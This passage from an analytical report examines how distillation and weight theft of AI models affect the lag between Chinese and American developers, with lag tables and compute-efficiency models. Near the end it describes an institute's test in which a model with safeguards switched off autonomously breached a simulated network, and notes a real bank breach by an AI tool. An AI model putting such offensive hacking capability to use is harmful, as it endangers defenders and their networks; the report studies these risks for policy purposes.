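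The American government has made similar accusations. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, 2026).

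In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. The committees wrote that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries that hid where requests came from.

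*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap at a record low of around 3 percent and attributes this to DeepSeek and the growing number of Chinese companies that match its advances.

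Fedasiuk wants sanctions on companies that obtain outputs by fraud, but thinks Washington overestimates how much of Chinese progress distillation explains. DeepSeek's efficiency breakthrough in January 2025 came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating many AI agents. Stopping unauthorized distillation would therefore "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

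### How far behind are the followers?

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, while the leading American models are closed. Open models' lag behind closed ones is therefore a reasonable guide to China's lag behind the United States.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the leading model on each day from January to late May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the leading model's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several later results.

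| Period | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
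| Mid-2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, which developers can tune their models to, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature chip technology and the crackdown on distillation.

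A percentage gap like China Daily's is hard to compare with a lag in months. SCSP gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 158, also a gap of about 3 percent. The leading score has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a five-point gap is a lag of roughly four months.

### A shifted position or a changed pace?

The measured lag is roughly constant, which means that the followers take roughly the same path as the leaders a few months later. If copying had given them a faster pace of their own, the lag would keep shrinking until they took the lead, and if they were progressing more slowly, it would keep growing. The followers must also have sped up when the leaders did. Epoch AI finds that progress at the frontier became almost twice as fast in April 2024, and the followers could not have stayed within months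 of it at their old pace.

A modest difference in pace could still be hard to see in the data. If Chinese developers progressed 20 percent faster than American ones, they would gain 2.4 months a year and close a seven-month lag in about three years. But the choice of statistical rule alone changes Epoch AI's estimate of the lag by two months, so such a trend could go unnoticed for most of a year.

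A constant lag also doesn't show that copying is responsible. Epoch AI guesses that China's overall disadvantage in compute has stayed about the same. If both sides' compute grew equally fast, that alone would keep the lag constant. SCSP likewise warns that convergence on benchmarks can't be used to separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The American part includes distillation, but also smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and the use of American models for everyday work. Smuggled chips alone may be about a third of China's stock, and they would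 help a company that copied nothing.

Ideas also spread without anyone copying a model. Using limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch AI thinks that just knowing a breakthrough is possible persuades other developers to pursue it.

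### Copying outputs and holding weights

Distillation transfers less than a theft of weights would. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models can also do well on the benchmarks their makers care about but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require broad knowledge. They probably still need reinforcement learning of their own to reason well across many kinds of task.

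Distilling a model doesn't take much text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion from Claude. That would be about 7,700 tokens per alleged exchange. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.2 billion tokens, so the alleged copying probably explains much less of DeepSeek's ability than of MiniMax's.

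Stolen weights would give a thief the whole model at once, without the losses of distillation. The thief could generate as much training text as its chips allowed, including the reasoning that companies often hide from customers. It could also steal a model that its developer had never released. A company that distills can copy only the models it has access to, and it has to train its own model on their outputs before it gains anything. Epoch AI assumes such a training run takes three months, which would account for most of a four-month lag.

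But a copier that uses distillation needs its own base model, training software and engineers, so it is ready to continue on its own when access ends. A thief that only ran stolen weights might not be. Stolen weights could therefore probably bring a thief closer to the victim at first than the measured lags suggest, but the thief might keep up less well afterwards.

### Shared software, unequal compute

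*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) shows why the developers with the most compute would still lead even if every software improvement reached all developers immediately, an assumption that favors the thief. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

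As a result, more developers can afford any given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer can also train a better model on the same budget, which they call the performance effect. The performance effect helps the largest spenders too, so they reach new capabilities first while everyone else is gaining access to the old ones.

For example, suppose a leader spends ten times as much on compute as a follower, both budgets stay constant, and efficiency triples every year. The follower matches the leader's present model after about 2.1 years. By then the leader can train a model with ten times as much effective compute, so the lag is still 2.1 years. Stealing the leader's present model gives the follower that model immediately, but it doesn't change what the follower's own budget can buy.

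Pilz and colleagues leave two things out of this simple version. Large developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some improvements secret, which widens the gap. Publishing a model's weights narrows the gap by spreading the model's abilities fully and irreversibly, and a theft gives one thief those abilities just as fully and irreversibly.

The lead could also shrink if extra compute stopped being useful. Programs that recognize handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvements hardly matter. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, makes a more general version of this argument, which is summarized in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026). The paper compares a leader whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year with a small developer that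 never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

The measure used here is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. More compute lowers the loss towards a minimum that no model can go below, and each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement than the last. In the table, a tenfold increase in effective compute removes 29 percent of the avoidable error, which is the part of the loss above that minimum. Algorithms double in efficiency every eight months and chips every two years, so a dollar buys four times as much effective compute each year.

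| Years | Small developer's avoidable error | Leader's avoidable error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 81 | 67 | 14 |
| 2 | 66 | 45 | 21 |
| 6 | 29 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 13 | 2 | 11 |

The gap peaks at about 24 after three and a half years and then shrinks, even though the leader is spending about 366,000 times as much as the small developer by year ten. If this is right, a second reason a stolen model loses its value is that the thief's own models, like everyone else's, would soon be nearly as good.

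The argument's weak point is the assumption that models with similar loss have similar abilities. A small difference in loss can separate a model that completes a long research project from one that fails halfway through, and time horizons have grown exponentially even as loss has become harder to reduce. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are themselves unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn from machine-generated data or discover things people don't know, and a model that automates research would do both. Frontier models have not clearly converged yet. According to SCSP's approximate figures, China's gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index narrowed from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025.

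The argument also assumes that small and large developers benefit equally from new algorithms. If the most valuable methods work best in large training runs, as the experiments with older network designs suggested, the small developer would catch up more slowly.

### Stealing again

A thief could try to avoid falling behind by stealing each new model. As in the earlier example of a stolen stock of progress, the victim's algorithmic efficiency, *A*, triples every year, and the thief has a tenth of the victim's compute. In this version, the thief steals all of *A* at the start and again after one and two years, then loses access.

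| Year | Victim | Thief, before that year's theft | Thief, after that year's theft | Thief if it had never stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.6 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 27 | 10.8 | No theft | 2.7 |
| 4 | 81 | 16.2 | No theft | 8.1 |
| 5 | 243 | 32.4 | No theft | 24.3 |
| 6 | 729 | 81 | No theft | 72.9 |

While the thefts continue, the thief's *A* triples every year, as the victim's does, but only a small part of this growth comes from the thief's own work. The thief can never get ahead of the victim this way, and any slowdown in the victim's progress slows the thief too.

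The gains from separate thefts don't accumulate. From year two onwards, the thief is in the same position as if it had stolen only once, in year two. After the last theft, the gain shrinks as it did in the earlier example.

A thief whose compute grew more slowly than the victim's would fall further behind every year on its own, but regular thefts would raise its growth rate to the victim's. A series of stolen models would also keep raising *m*, the productivity of the thief's compute in research, which a single stolen model cannot do. Both benefits depend on continued access to the victim's models.

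This makes theft most valuable when the victim slows down, which is the case that concerns tilmanr and Schaeffer. Suppose the victim in the table stopped all progress after year two. Without any theft, the thief would need another 2.1 years to catch up. If it had just copied the victim's work, it would take the lead immediately, even though it progresses slowly. A victim that paused for safety work would then have no time to do it before the thief overtook it.

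### When access ends

A victim can end a thief's access by improving its security, and a company whose models are being distilled can block accounts or offer its best models only to selected customers. But distillation is difficult to stop completely. Martindale reports that direct attacks may be fairly easy to stop, but that copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model.

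Earlier estimates put the growth of effective compute at about fifteenfold a year. At that pace, a developer with the leader's algorithms and a tenth of its compute is about ten months behind. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage "several times" without closing it. If "several" means three, this rough calculation puts the lag at about five months, which is close to the measured figures.

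The match may be a coincidence, since the threefold gain is a guess. By this calculation, losing distillation would raise the lag from about five months to about ten, where it would stay as long as both sides' compute kept growing equally fast. Ahmed's warning of a nine-month lag would fit this, although export controls tightened at the same time and could also lengthen the lag. A lag that kept growing for years would instead point to slower growth in compute.

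### Capabilities that are useful at once

A one-time gain is enough for a thief if the stolen model can already do what the thief wants. Three years after a theft, the victim may have much better models, but the stolen one can still do everything it could on the first day. This matters most for capabilities with a threshold, where a model good enough to do the job once can do it many times.

Hacking is the clearest current example. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI models on a simulated company network that AISI built with no intended way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

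The $78 million that OpenAI spent on training GPT-4 would pay for about 460,000 runs at the median cost. A thief pays only for the runs, not the training, so a shortage of chips would hardly limit this use of a stolen model. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, as a thief could. Real attacks would be harder than in this test, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup error gave the models extra access.

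Attackers don't always need a leading model. According to the House committees, an attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026.

For such uses, a stolen model's value depends on whether the thief gets the capability before others have prepared for it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best models first. A lag of four to seven months gives defenders that long to find and repair weaknesses, but a theft on the day a model is finished would leave them no time. The victim could still use its larger supply of compute to run more copies for defense. Pilz and colleagues caution that even a better and larger defense may fail where the technology favors the attacker.

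A one-time gain is worth much less when the thief has to outperform competitors. In algorithmic trading, a slightly faster program can take most of the profit, so a stolen model may earn money only until competitors have a better one. Commercial AI is partly like this. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". A thief selling last year's model would also be behind, but could still do well with customers who only need last year's tasks done cheaply.
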